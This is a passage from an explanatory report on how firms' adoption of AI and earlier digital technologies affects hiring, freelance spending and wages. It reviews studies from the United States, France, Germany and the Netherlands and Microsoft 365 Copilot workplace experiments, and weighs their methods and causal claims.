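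The growth came mostly from the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies. Heavy spenders there grew by 13.4 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 27 percent. Professional and technical services had a smaller increase that may be due to chance, and the estimates for the other sectors were close to zero or very imprecise. Across all sectors combined, heavy spenders added staff in most kinds of jobs, including sales (10.3 percent), administration (7.8 percent) and engineering (7.3 percent).

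About 95 percent of the adopters' employees worked at light spenders, an estimate based on multiplying the number of firms by their average headcount. Headcount grew by 10 percent at heavy spenders, but the typical employee of an adopting firm worked at a firm with no clear change in headcount. The entry-level share of staff fell by about half a percentage point at light spenders and rose by 1.1 points at heavy spenders.

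### Whether growing firms simply buy more AI

Firms that spent heavily on AI were already growing more than five times as fast before adopting it as firms that never adopted. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of non-adopters. A start-up that has just raised money may hire ten people and buy AI subscriptions in the same month without either causing the other.

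Kharazian and colleagues try to solve this by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later. If one firm starts paying for AI in January 2024 and another in July 2025, the second can serve as a comparison for the first until it adopts. Both firms chose to buy AI, so they are probably more alike than an adopter and a firm that never does. The researchers also control for sector, and compare heavy spenders only with future heavy spenders and light spenders only with future light spenders.

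The researchers checked whether headcount in the two groups was already diverging before adoption. For light spenders, the difference was not statistically significant in any of the 11 months tested. For heavy spenders, it was significant in 3 months, more than chance alone would usually produce. It was not significant in any month for heavy spenders in the information sector, which makes the result for that group more credible. When firms that never adopted were used as the comparison instead, the difference was significant in 8 months for heavy spenders and in all 11 for light spenders, so later adopters were the better comparison.

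The firms grew similarly before adoption, but that does not explain why one adopted in 2024 and another in 2025. If firms buy AI when they begin to expand, the earlier adopter will pull ahead of the later one even if AI has no effect. Raymond and Dillon's contract dates avoid this problem, and they found that adoption reduced technical hiring. At the heavy spenders, by contrast, engineering headcount rose. Both results could be right, because the firms averaged 8,000 employees in one study and 27 in the other. But the difference between them is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of the growth.

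The definition of heavy spending may add to the problem, because it divides spending after adoption by headcount before adoption. If a firm with 20 employees hires five more in its first month and buys a $25 subscription for everyone, it spends $625, or about $31 for each of the original 20. Without the new hires, it would have spent $25 for each. Some firms may therefore count as heavy spenders because they were hiring.

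The size of the effect is also hard to explain by AI alone. A firm with 27 employees that spent the average amount for heavy spenders would pay about $900 a month for AI, or $11,000 a year. Growth of 10.2 percent means almost three more employees, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. AI spending may have risen after the first three months, and a cheap tool can be very valuable to a software company. Still, AI more likely contributed to the growth of some of these firms than produced the whole 10 percent.

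Kharazian and colleagues advise young people choosing between otherwise similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. Their data offer some support, since firms that use AI are more likely to be hiring. But the study does not follow individuals, so it cannot show whether people who joined these firms earned more or kept their jobs longer.

### Three cents of AI for a dollar of freelance work

Another result from Ramp's records seems to point the other way. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) found that some firms increased their AI spending by about three cents for each dollar they cut from labour spending. Stevens also co-wrote the headcount study.

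The labour data cover only freelance work bought through seven online marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr. They exclude the firms' own employees and any freelancers found and paid in other ways. The AI spending data cover only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. All of the firms were buying freelance work through these marketplaces in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Stevens grouped the firms by the share of their spending that went to the freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. Firms in the top group spent at least 75 percent of their Ramp budget there, and firms in the bottom group spent up to 25 percent. If AI can replace freelancers, the top group should have cut its freelance spending and turned to AI more than the other groups did.

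By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the first group than in the last, and AI's share had risen by 0.8 points more. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents more spent on AI for each dollar less spent on the marketplaces. Stevens's own estimate, from repeatedly resampling the data, is three cents. For firms that had spent between 50 and 75 percent of their budget on the marketplaces, the estimate is 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

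That range does not show what it costs to replace a freelancer with AI. A firm may have stopped using a marketplace because it dropped the work, hired an employee to do it or began paying the freelancer directly. In each case, the calculation counts the fall in freelance spending as replacement by AI. The estimate also leaves out other AI suppliers and the time employees spend using the tools and correcting the output.

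Some of the decline would probably have happened without AI. A firm that spends 75% of its budget on freelancers in one quarter may be in the middle of an unusual project, and its freelance share will fall when the project ends. Stevens notes that the most reliant firms had already spent significantly more on the marketplaces at the end of 2021, so their spending may have been falling before ChatGPT. The figures are also shares of total spending, so a growing firm's freelance share can fall even if it pays its freelancers as much as before.

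Across all firms in the data, however, the amount spent on the marketplaces began to shrink in 2024, so growth in total spending does not explain the decline. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

### How headcount can rise while freelancers lose work

Suppose a software company with 27 employees pays freelancers $60,000 a year to translate its website and write product descriptions. It replaces them with AI that costs $1,800 a year, or three cents for every dollar it spent on freelancers. The company also wins new customers and hires three salespeople, so its headcount rises by 11 percent. Dropping the freelancers does not reduce its headcount because they were never on its payroll.

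Freelance work may be particularly easy to replace because firms often hire a freelancer for a single task, such as a translation, so the freelancer cannot move to other tasks as an employee can. Firms can also stop ordering work from a freelancer more easily than they can dismiss an employee.

Spending on online freelance marketplaces was also small, falling from 0.66 percent of the firms' total spending at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. This rise was more than five times as large as the fall in freelance spending, so most of the money for AI must have come from elsewhere. Stevens says the results do not show a fall in total demand for labour.

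For some freelancers, though, the loss may be large. Stevens cites research on online marketplaces which found that demand fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. Demand for skills such as building chatbots stayed the same or grew.

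## Whether the first computer users earned more

Economists cannot tell from headcounts whether using AI raises employees' pay. They asked the same question about office computers in the 1990s. American workers who used a computer earned about a fifth more than similar workers who did not. But French researchers who followed individual workers over time found that most of the pay gap between users and non-users existed before the users got their computers.

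### The premium in the United States

Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used the Current Population Survey, the American government's monthly household survey. In October 1984 and October 1989, interviewers asked people whether they directly used a computer at work. The share who did rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent. Krueger had pay data for about 13,000 workers in each year and estimated this regression:

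log hourly wage = α × uses a computer at work + β × other characteristics + error

"Uses a computer at work" is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else. The other characteristics include education, experience, sex, race and union membership. The coefficient α measures how much more users earn than non-users with the same characteristics. Because the wage is in logarithms, an α of 0.170 means that users earn 18.5 percent more.

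| What the comparison holds constant | Premium in 1984 | Premium in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Personal characteristics | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| Personal characteristics and occupation | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Personal characteristics, occupation and industry | 9.0% | 11.4% |

It is not obvious whether to control for occupation. If a typist learns to use a computer and gets a better job in another occupation, controlling for occupation leaves out that gain in pay. But if well-paid occupations got computers first, not controlling for occupation makes their higher pay look like an effect of computers. The version of the paper published in 1993 puts the wage premium for using a computer at 10 to 15 percent.

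### Why Krueger thought the skill was paying off

Computer users may have been more capable workers who would have earned more anyway. One of Krueger's checks was to look at people who used a computer only at home. If ability explained the premium, they should also have earned a lot more than non-users. In 1989 they earned about 7 percent more, compared with about 18 percent for people who used one only at work.

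Krueger also compared people in the same job. Secretaries who used a computer earned about 6 percent more than other secretaries in 1984 and 9 percent more in 1989. In a telephone survey of 83 temporary employment agencies, nearly all said that employers would pay more for a secretary with computer skills. The agencies put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with these skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them. Many agencies paid for computer training themselves.

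Another survey covered young people who had left education after high school, and it included their grades and test scores. Controlling for these hardly changed the premium. The premium also did not fall between 1984 and 1989, when the share of workers using computers rose by half. If employers had given computers to their best workers first and then to weaker ones, the premium should have shrunk.

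Krueger tentatively concluded that computer skills raised pay, but expected the premium to fall as more people learned them. By 1989, over half of American students were getting computer training at school.

### The premium for using a pencil

In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1996), DiNardo and Pischke applied the same method to three surveys of West German workers, each with just under 30,000 respondents. The surveys asked about many tools besides computers. The table shows how much more users of each tool earned than similar non-users, with the paper's coefficients converted to percentages. The last column compares workers in the same detailed occupation.

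| Tool | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1991/92, same occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 12% | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| Calculator | 9% | 14% | 14% | 6% |
| Telephone | 14% | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| Pen or pencil | 13% | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| Working while sitting | 11% | 11% | – | – |
| Hand tool, such as a hammer | −11% | −8% | −9% | – |

The German computer premium was close to the American one, but so was the premium for a pencil. Almost anyone can use a pencil, so employers are unlikely to pay extra for the skill. People who write at work probably earn more because they tend to have office jobs, or abilities that the survey did not measure. The regression's estimate therefore has two parts:

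estimated premium = effect of the tool on pay + extra pay its users would have earned anyway

For pencils, the first part is close to zero, so the second must be about 14 percent in 1991/92. Large differences between workers therefore remain after controlling for education, experience and the rest. Computer users also tend to have office jobs, so their 19 percent may include a similar difference.

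The pencil result does not show how large that difference is. If computer users would have earned 4 percent more anyway, the computer added about 15 percent to their pay, and if they would have earned 19 percent more, it added nothing. The regression estimate would be the same in either case. DiNardo and Pischke therefore claim only that this method cannot separate an effect of computers on pay from a difference between the workers, not that computers had no effect.

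Some of their results are consistent with computers raising pay. When they put all the tools into one regression, the computer premium in 1991/92 was still about 13 percent, while the premiums for the other tools fell to 4 or 5 percent. In the American survey of young people, the premium was 12 percent for computers and only 2 percent for calculators. But using a computer may just be a better sign of a good job than using a pencil or a calculator.

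This also makes Krueger's checks less convincing. Pay differences between more and less skilled Americans widened in the 1980s, so a premium that reflected general ability could have held up even as computers spread. In the survey of young people, those with higher test scores earned slightly less, which makes the scores a poor measure of the abilities that employers pay for. The agencies' figures imply a premium of about 40 percent, over four times what Krueger found among secretaries in 1989. Krueger inferred that the household survey might understate the premium, but the agencies may not have had otherwise identical secretaries in mind.

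### Following the same workers in France

A more direct test is to check what computer users earned before they started using one. Gollac and Kramarz did this in *Utilisation de l'informatique, salaire et risque de chômage*, a report for the French government's planning agency. They used surveys that recorded the same employees' pay in 1991, 1992 and 1993. The 1993 survey also asked employees whether they used a computer and when they had started.

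With controls like Krueger's, French computer users earned 18 percent more per hour than non-users. Gollac and Kramarz then tried to explain the gap with more information about the workers' jobs. These figures are for monthly pay:

| What the comparison also holds constant, step by step | Computer premium |
|---|---|
| Personal characteristics and working hours | 17% |
| Use of other technology, such as fax machines | 10% |
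| Type, size and location of the employer, and years with the employer | 6% |
| Whether the worker supervises others | 4% |
| How the work and working hours are organised | 3% |

Most of the premium thus went to people with other advantages, such as a job at a large employer or a position of authority. But the later steps may remove some of the computer's real effect, because being good with computers may help a worker become a supervisor.

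The data on the same people over time avoid this problem by comparing each worker with their own earlier pay. In simplified form, the regression is:

log wage = worker's usual level + effect of using a computer + effect of years of computer use + other factors + error

As with difference-in-differences, any pay advantage workers had before they got a computer counts as part of their usual pay, not as an effect of the computer.

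Gollac and Kramarz found that pay hardly rose when workers started using a computer. In one version of their analysis, experience with computers added 0.7 percent to pay in the first year and smaller amounts after that, for a total of up to about 2.5 percent after four or five years. In another, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999), in *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, estimated that using a computer raised wages by 2 percent in total, while users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users. By these figures, roughly nine-tenths of the gap existed before the users started working with computers. Entorf and Kramarz (1998), in *The impact of new technologies on wages*, reached a similar conclusion with earlier data. According to a review, Bouabdallah and Villeval's *Existe-t-il une prime salariale à l'innovation?* (2000), workers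 who first used the new technology in 1987 got no immediate raise, and five years of experience with it raised their pay by only about 2 percent.

People may misremember when they started using a computer. If a worker began in 1992 but reports 1991, the regression measures the raise in the wrong year and underestimates it. Gollac and Kramarz calculated that even if half of the dates were wrong, the immediate gain would be at most 3.5 percent. A 1997 working paper by Entorf and colleagues set an upper limit of 4 percent for the total return.

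The French data also cover only three years of pay for each person, and only people who had a job in all three. A gain that comes much later, such as a promotion, might not appear in them. Pay may not be the only benefit, since Entorf and colleagues found that computer users were less likely to lose their jobs, as long as bad business conditions did not last too long.

The economist Brian Bell got a different result in Britain. Bell followed people born in 1958 and found that about two-thirds of the computer premium remained after accounting for their earlier pay. But Bell compared their pay at ages 23 and 33, and abler workers' pay often grows faster between those ages whether or not they use a computer. Bell also had to assume that none of them had used a computer in 1981. The French evidence is stronger because it covers workers of all ages and includes when they started using computers.

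### Why a useful tool may not raise its user's pay

A computer can make someone much more productive, but an employer does not need to pay extra for the skill if other people can learn it quickly. Only about half of French computer users had received any special training, and half of the courses lasted less than a week. One manager told the French researchers that listing Word or Excel on a CV was like listing a driving licence, but thought that knowing SAP, a more specialised business program, could help someone find a new job.

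Testing this explanation requires data on who has a skill, who uses it, and how both change over time. If scarcity determines the premium, the premium should fall as the skill spreads. People who have the skill but don't use it should also earn more, because they could otherwise move to an employer that would pay for it. The German survey of 1979 covered both skill and use. About two-thirds of the people with computer skills did not use a computer at work, yet they earned about 14 percent more than similar workers without these skills. This fits the scarcity explanation, but DiNardo and Pischke point out that people who learned computing in the 1970s may also have been unusually enterprising. Among the young Americans, only those who used a computer at work earned more. Pay records from before and after people learned the skill would help to separate the two explanations.

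Alternatively, the skill may be valuable and the employer may keep the gain. The employer owns the computer, and a worker who knows only that firm's system cannot easily take the skill elsewhere. Pay scales can also prevent a quick raise. Only 6 percent of French users said using a computer had moved them to a higher grade or step.

Krueger considered whether the premium was the workers' share of their employers' gains from computers. If so, it should be larger for union members, who have more bargaining power. It was about 8 percent for them and 20 percent for other workers. But unions tend to narrow all pay differences based on skill, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain employers kept.

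Testing whether employers keep the gain from computer use would take linked employer-employee data covering pay and either output or profit per worker, before and after adoption. If employers keep the gain, output per worker should rise at firms that adopt computers, while the pay of workers who stay does not. If the skill is useful elsewhere, workers who move to another employer should get a raise. The American and German surveys did not measure employers' output or follow workers between jobs.

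Finally, firms may give a new tool first to workers they already pay well for the abilities that make them good at using it. In France, long-serving employees were more likely to have a computer, and Gollac and Kramarz suggest that firms chose people they trusted. Good users were also curious and got help from colleagues, both of which were useful before computers arrived. Workers slightly above the middle in education and position were the most likely to use a computer, ahead of the highest-ranking staff, perhaps because senior managers saw computing as a technician's skill.

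Testing this explanation requires knowing each worker's pay before adoption and the date they started. The French studies could test it because they had both, which Krueger lacked. Several years of earlier pay data would make the test stronger by showing whether users' pay was already rising faster. The strongest test would be to give the tool to randomly chosen workers and follow their pay for years. Without such a test, the pay gap between Danish chatbot users and non-users, like the computer premium, could reflect higher pay that users would have earned anyway.

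## Workers at German and Dutch firms that invested early in digital technology

Most of the wage premium for computer users existed before they got their computers, so studying newer technology requires workers' pay histories as well as data on their employers' investments. Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands have combined the two. In Germany, people whose employers invested in digital technology had steadier jobs or slightly faster wage growth than other workers, though much of this advantage existed before the investment. In the Netherlands, long-serving employees lost about a tenth of a year's pay after their employer suddenly spent a lot on automation.

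Neither group of researchers knew which employees used the new technology, so if an office moved to cloud computing, they counted its cleaners in the same way as its programmers.

### How the German study defined adopters

Genz and four co-authors surveyed 2,032 German establishments in spring 2016 for *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?* (Genz, Gregory and colleagues, 2021). They asked a manager at each one to divide its equipment into three classes, once for 2016 and once, from memory, for 2011:

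| Class | Office equipment | Production equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-digital | Telephones, fax machines | Drills, motor vehicles |
| Older digital | Computers, electronic checkouts | Computer-controlled machine tools, industrial robots |
| Newest connected | Cloud computing, analysis of big data, online platforms | Smart factories, machines linked through the internet |

Each establishment is classified by the type of equipment whose share of its total equipment grew most between 2011 and 2016, or by the type that already had the largest share if the shares did not change. Of the establishments, 29 percent invested mainly in non-digital equipment, 49 percent in older digital technology and 22 percent in the newest technology. The first group serves as the non-adopters.

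The newest class includes AI but is much broader. A wholesaler that moved its files to the cloud and began selling through an online platform could belong to it without using any machine learning. Even in this group, the newest technology made up only 23 percent of equipment in 2016, up from 12 percent in 2011. The results therefore apply to early adopters of connected technology in general and cannot isolate the effect of AI.

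The researchers linked the survey to the social security records of 172,714 people who worked at these establishments in June 2011 and followed them until 2016. The records include daily pay and every change of employer but not exact hours, so the wage analysis covers only full-time workers.

### How the estimates shrink with controls

Workers at adopting establishments were already better paid and more educated in 2011. Average daily pay was €72 at non-adopters, €85 at establishments that invested in older digital technology and €90 at those that invested in the newest. The share of workers with a university degree was 8 percent at non-adopters, compared with 17 and 18 percent in the other two groups.

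Genz and colleagues estimated this regression:

outcome = a × employer invested in older digital technology + b × employer invested in newest technology + controls + error

The coefficients a and b measure how workers at each type of adopter fared relative to workers at non-adopters. The personal controls include age, sex, education, years with the employer and employment history. The employer controls are size, sector and federal state. Stayers are workers who were still with their original employer in 2016.

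| Difference from workers at non-adopters, 2011–2016 | No controls | Personal controls | Personal and employer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older digital technology** | | | |
| Days with original employer | +135 | +63 | +63 |
| Stayers' wage growth, in percentage points | +1.6* | +1.7* | +2.3* |
| Stayers' total earnings over five years | +20.5% | +15.9% | +8.8% |
| **Newest technology** | | | |
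| Days with original employer | +76* | +19* | +21* |
| Stayers' wage growth, in percentage points | +2.7 | +2.7 | +2.7† |
| Stayers' total earnings over five years | +22.8% | +17.3% | +5.5%* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero. † Significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

The controls remove more than half of both the extra days and the extra earnings, so much of the original gap came from differences in the kinds of workers and employers in each group. The remaining gaps are estimated imprecisely. For example, the margin of error for the 63 extra days at older digital adopters runs from about 4 to 121 days.

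At establishments that invested in the newest technology, wage growth is the only one of these outcomes that shows any sign of a gain after all the controls. Wages grew an extra 2.7 percentage points over five years, or about half a point a year, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to almost 6 points. Genz and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because the newest technology is less productive than people hoped, or because these employers were still in the costly early phase, before the benefits arrived.

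### Higher earnings or higher starting pay

The 8.8 percent gain in earnings, about €14,500 over five years, looks like the best evidence that workers benefit when their employer adopts early. Genz and colleagues attribute it to more days of work and faster wage growth, but these can explain only about half of it. The 63 extra days are 3.4 percent of five years. If stayers' wage advantage grows gradually to 2.3 percent over five years, it averages only about 1.2 percent.

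The rest probably comes from higher starting pay. Total earnings depend on starting pay as well as raises, and the controls do not include pay in 2011. Daily pay that year was 19 percent higher at adopters of older digital technology than at non-adopters, and 25 percent higher at adopters of the newest technology. These gaps are close to the differences in five-year earnings before controls. The wage growth estimates are better evidence because they measure changes in pay.

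Those estimates do not prove that the technology raised wages either, and Genz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other causes. The study measures investment and wage growth over the same five years, so thriving firms may have both invested more and given bigger raises. To account for differences between workers, the researchers also compared each worker's pay across years and got similar results, but this does not remove the effect of a firm doing well in the years when it invested.

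### Workers who moved to another employer

Genz and colleagues also examined whether experience with new technology paid off for workers who had moved to another employer by 2016. Compared with workers who had left non-adopters, wages grew 8.1 percentage points less for those who had left firms that had adopted older digital technology and 11.9 points less for those who had left adopters of the newest technology. Both groups' wages still rose, and their total earnings over the five years were no lower than those of workers who had left non-adopters.

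The lower wage growth of workers who left adopters does not support the idea that they took a valuable new skill elsewhere. But it is weak evidence that adoption harmed them, because adopters paid more to begin with. Suppose two accountants both move to a firm that pays €100 a day. One previously earned €90 at an adopter and gets an 11 percent raise. The other earned €72 at a non-adopter and gets a 39 percent raise. The first accountant's wage growth is 28 percentage points lower, although both now earn the same.

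Pay after a move also depends on why the worker left. Someone who resigns to take a better offer usually gets a raise, while someone whose employer no longer needs them may have to accept less. The comparison of switchers combines both groups, and their proportions may differ between adopters and non-adopters.

### Which workers gained most

The gains were mostly in services. Among workers who stayed with a service employer, wages grew 3.7 points more if the employer had invested in older digital technology and 3.8 points more if it had invested in the newest. In manufacturing, the differences were 0.4 and 1.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Genz and colleagues suggest that production machinery, such as robots, replaces more labour than office technology does.

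IT staff gained the most of any occupation. They spent 236 more days with their original employer at firms that adopted older digital technology and 286 more at firms that adopted the newest, where the wages of those who stayed also grew by an extra 7 points. But only about 3 percent of the workers were in IT jobs, so these gains barely affect the overall averages.

Some less skilled workers did worse. Helpers, who do the simplest jobs, spent 99 fewer days with their original employer if it had invested in the newest technology. Among workers who stayed with their employer, those without vocational training had 5.4 points less wage growth at firms that had adopted older digital technology than at non-adopters. Workers with vocational training did better at both types of adopter, while university graduates had no clear gain. Genz and colleagues point out that in Germany many people in demanding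 jobs, such as production planning, trained through an apprenticeship-style programme instead of a degree.

Hiring followed a similar pattern. Among people who took a new job, either at a firm that had adopted the newest technology or at one that had not, those in the most complex jobs were about 15 percentage points more likely to have joined an adopter. The researchers tested many groups and outcomes, so chance could explain some of these differences. Taken together, though, the differences suggest that demand shifted towards people with specialised skills.

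### Routine jobs at the most advanced establishments

A follow-up study, *De-Routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Arntz, Genz and colleagues, 2024), used the same survey to test whether the newest technology replaces routine jobs, which consist mainly of tasks with fixed rules. These jobs' share of German employment fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2011 and 2016. It fell most among workers at "frontier adopters", establishments that had invested mainly in the newest technology.

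Arntz and colleagues used a stricter definition of adoption. They classified each establishment by the type of technology it had put the most money into, based on managers' answers and estimates of the value of its equipment. Only 172 of the 1,660 establishments they studied were frontier adopters by this definition, or 7.9 percent of German establishments after weighting. Under a rule based on equipment shares, like the one in the earlier study, 509 would have counted, but about two-thirds of those had invested more money in older technology. The main finding about routine jobs is similar under both rules, but the earlier wage results for the "newest technology" group largely describe establishments that a stricter rule would put in a different group.

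The average frontier adopter did not reduce its share of routine jobs, and may have increased it slightly. The share among all workers at these establishments can still fall. For example, if nine establishments with 10 employees each go from 50 to 60 percent routine jobs, and one with 910 employees goes from 50 to 40 percent, the average establishment's share rises by 8 percentage points. But most people work at the large one, so the share among all 1,000 employees falls from 50 to about 42 percent.

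With controls for industry, age and pay level, the change in the routine share was 12.9 points lower at frontier adopters with at least 200 employees than at those with fewer than 10. Adding controls for the existing workforce, equipment, and changes in skill needs and training reduced the difference to 6.2 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Large employers may therefore have replaced routine work because they changed jobs and training along with the technology.

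The other reason for the decline was that frontier adopters that already employed many people in non-routine office and professional jobs grew faster than the rest. Adopters whose share of these jobs was ten percentage points higher in 2011 had, on average, nearly 3 percent more employment growth by 2016. The published version, *Frontier Technology Adopters and the Aggregate Decline of Routine Jobs* (Arntz, Genz and colleagues, 2026), likewise attributes the decline to large adopters and to those that had few routine jobs to begin with.

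The decline may reflect faster growth in other jobs rather than dismissals, as may the smaller share of managers at firms that hired AI specialists.

### When Dutch firms suddenly spent more on automation

A Dutch study, *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), found clearer evidence of harm. It used the accounts of 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016, which list payments to outside suppliers of automation services. The payments, for technology such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, averaged about €1,000 per worker a year but often came in bursts.

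Bessen and colleagues used the bursts to date each firm's automation. A year counts as a spike if it meets this condition:

automation spending that year ÷ firm's average total costs ≥ 3 × the firm's average for this ratio in other years

If a supermarket chain usually spends 0.3 percent of its costs on automation and one year spends 1.2 percent, that year counts as a spike. About 29 percent of firms had at least one spike. If a firm had several, the researchers used the largest.

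Employment was growing faster at firms that automated than at firms that did not, by about 2 percent a year. But the same researchers found in a companion paper, *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), that employment growth slowed markedly around the automation spike.

Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that automated with workers at firms that automated at least five years later, to avoid mistaking the faster growth for an effect of automation. For a firm with a spike in 2006, the comparison runs from 2003 to 2010, and the comparison firms have their spikes in 2011 or later. They studied spikes from 2003 to 2011 and included only workers who had been with their employer for at least three years. They matched each one with workers in the same sector who had similar pay in each of the three years before the spike.

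Relative to the comparison group, workers' annual earnings were down about 1 percent in the year of the spike and about 3 percent four years later. Over the five years, the losses added up to 10 percent of one year's earnings, or about €4,000 per worker. In the 2025 published version by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, the total loss is 9 percent.

Workers at automating firms were also more likely to leave their employer. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of those still at the firm left, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Over the five years, workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days without a job. Some retired early. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about €600 of the €4,000, or 15 percent.

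Bessen and colleagues found no strong evidence that daily pay fell for those in work, and they attribute the losses mainly to time without a job. But 13 days without a job is less than 4 percent of a year, which does not easily explain a 10 percent loss. An average fall in daily pay of slightly over 1 percent would account for the rest. Such a fall might be hard to detect, and it could reflect shorter hours, which the data do not include.

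The losses were larger for older workers and those at small firms. In the published version, they were also larger for workers with a middle level of education. The €4,000 average includes people who kept their jobs, so some of those who lost work probably lost much more.

The comparison with later automators leaves the same doubt about timing as the study of American AI spending. A firm might automate when its business changes in a way that would have led it to cut staff anyway. Similar pay before the spike does not remove this doubt, because the researchers matched workers on that pay. Bessen and colleagues partly address it by reporting that firms' characteristics did little to predict when they would automate. They also checked their results without firms that had a takeover, split or restructuring around the same time.

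### Why the German and Dutch results differ

The German and Dutch results are more consistent than they look from the headline figures, because the studies cover different technologies. The Dutch firms were paying specialists to automate work. The older digital technology in the German study includes ordinary computers, and Bessen and colleagues found no similar losses when Dutch firms invested in computers. Both results fit the view that a computer often helps its user with a task, while a self-service checkout takes over much of the cashier's work.

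The German estimates may also be too favourable, because Genz and colleagues compared adopters with non-adopters. Bessen and colleagues avoided that comparison because automating firms were already growing faster. If German adopters were growing faster too, their workers would have had steadier jobs even without the new technology.

| | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any increase in digital equipment, from computers to AI | A burst of spending on automation services |
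| Workers | Everyone employed there in 2011 | People with at least three years at the firm |
| Comparison | Workers at non-adopters | Workers at firms that automated at least five years later |
| Main result | More stable jobs or slightly faster wage growth | More departures and lower earnings |

The German wage results also leave out anyone who was no longer in regular employment in 2016. If a firm dismisses its least productive staff and gives everyone else a raise, the results include the raises but not the dismissed workers who remain unemployed. The Dutch earnings figures include people with no job.

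Genz and colleagues separately counted days of unemployment for all the workers and found no clear increase. For older digital technology, the margin of error runs from about 27 fewer days to 4 more, which is fairly strong evidence against a loss like the Dutch one. For the newest technology, it runs from about 20 fewer days to 25 more, and the 13-day increase found in the Netherlands is well within that range. However, the Dutch figure includes all time without a job, not just registered unemployment.

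Roesch (2024), in *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals*, studied Dutch firms after spikes in automation spending and reports a separation rate of 24 percent at multinationals and 11 percent at domestic firms. Wages of the workers who stayed rose by 2 percent at the multinationals, and by 5 to 8 percent for managers and people with a background in science or computing. At the domestic firms, remaining workers' wages fell by 1.4 percent, with losses mostly among less educated workers.

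## How people change the way they work when given an AI assistant: experiments inside firms

The German and Dutch researchers knew what employers had invested in but not which employees used it. Experiments with AI assistants avoid this problem, because researchers know who had access to the tool and software records what people did at work. Office workers with access to Microsoft's assistant spent over an hour less on email each week but just as long in meetings. Customer-support agents with an earlier assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and newcomers gained the most. People's own estimates of the time they save are less reliable. In one trial, AI slowed programmers down, but they believed it had made them faster.

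### Office workers with Microsoft 365 Copilot

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran an experiment with 66 large firms on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. It can summarise a chain of emails, draft a reply or list what people need to do after a meeting. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot, which helps with programming. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers, half of whom were chosen at random to receive access for six months. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, but Dillon and colleagues say the company reviewed the paper only for privacy.

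Microsoft's software logged when people handled email, attended video meetings and edited documents, but the researchers could not see the content. They compared the change in each worker's habits after getting the AI assistant with the change among colleagues at the same firm who had no access to it.

| | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email per week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
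| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Working hours in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Email conversations replied to per week | 13.6 | −0.1* | −0.2* |
| Hours in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 | +0.1* | +0.2* |
| Hours from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03* | +0.07* |

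\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effect of access is an average over everyone with a licence, including the tenth who never used Copilot. Dillon and colleagues used the random assignment as an instrument to estimate the effect of regular use, defined as use in at least half of the weeks. The figures imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. Dividing the 1.3 hours saved through access by 0.36 gives a saving of 3.6 hours for regular users. This estimate is too high if people who used Copilot less often also saved time, because it attributes the whole saving to regular users.

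A 2026 revision of the paper gives a lower figure for a broader group of users. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the 80 percent of workers with access who used Copilot in the second half of the trial saved about two hours a week, or 17 percent of their email time. The average for everyone with access hardly changed and is now 1.4 hours.

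The workers replied to as many conversations as before, so they did not save time by neglecting their email. The logs may overstate the saving a little, because time spent asking Copilot about a client's email in its separate chat window may not count as time in Outlook. The logs also don't show whether people did anything useful with the hour they gained.

### Why email changed before meetings

Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, yet they spent as much time in meetings as before, possibly because better meetings encourage people to hold more of them. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a team may move its brainstorming into meetings once it has a tool to take notes. Any time saved on routine meetings would then go into new ones.

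Dillon and colleagues favour the other explanation, that people can change their email habits on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to change meetings. A worker can let Copilot summarise the inbox without telling anyone, but the whole team has to agree to cut a weekly meeting from an hour to half an hour. The median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it.

The logs fit this explanation better. If teams had been using meetings for new purposes, the mix of meetings should have changed, but it barely did. Workers with access to the AI assistant became slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves.

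Dillon and colleagues found that changes were not clearly bigger in teams where more people had Copilot, although one might expect them to be if coordination is the obstacle. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, because even in the half of the sample with the most access, an average of only 37 percent of close colleagues had a licence.

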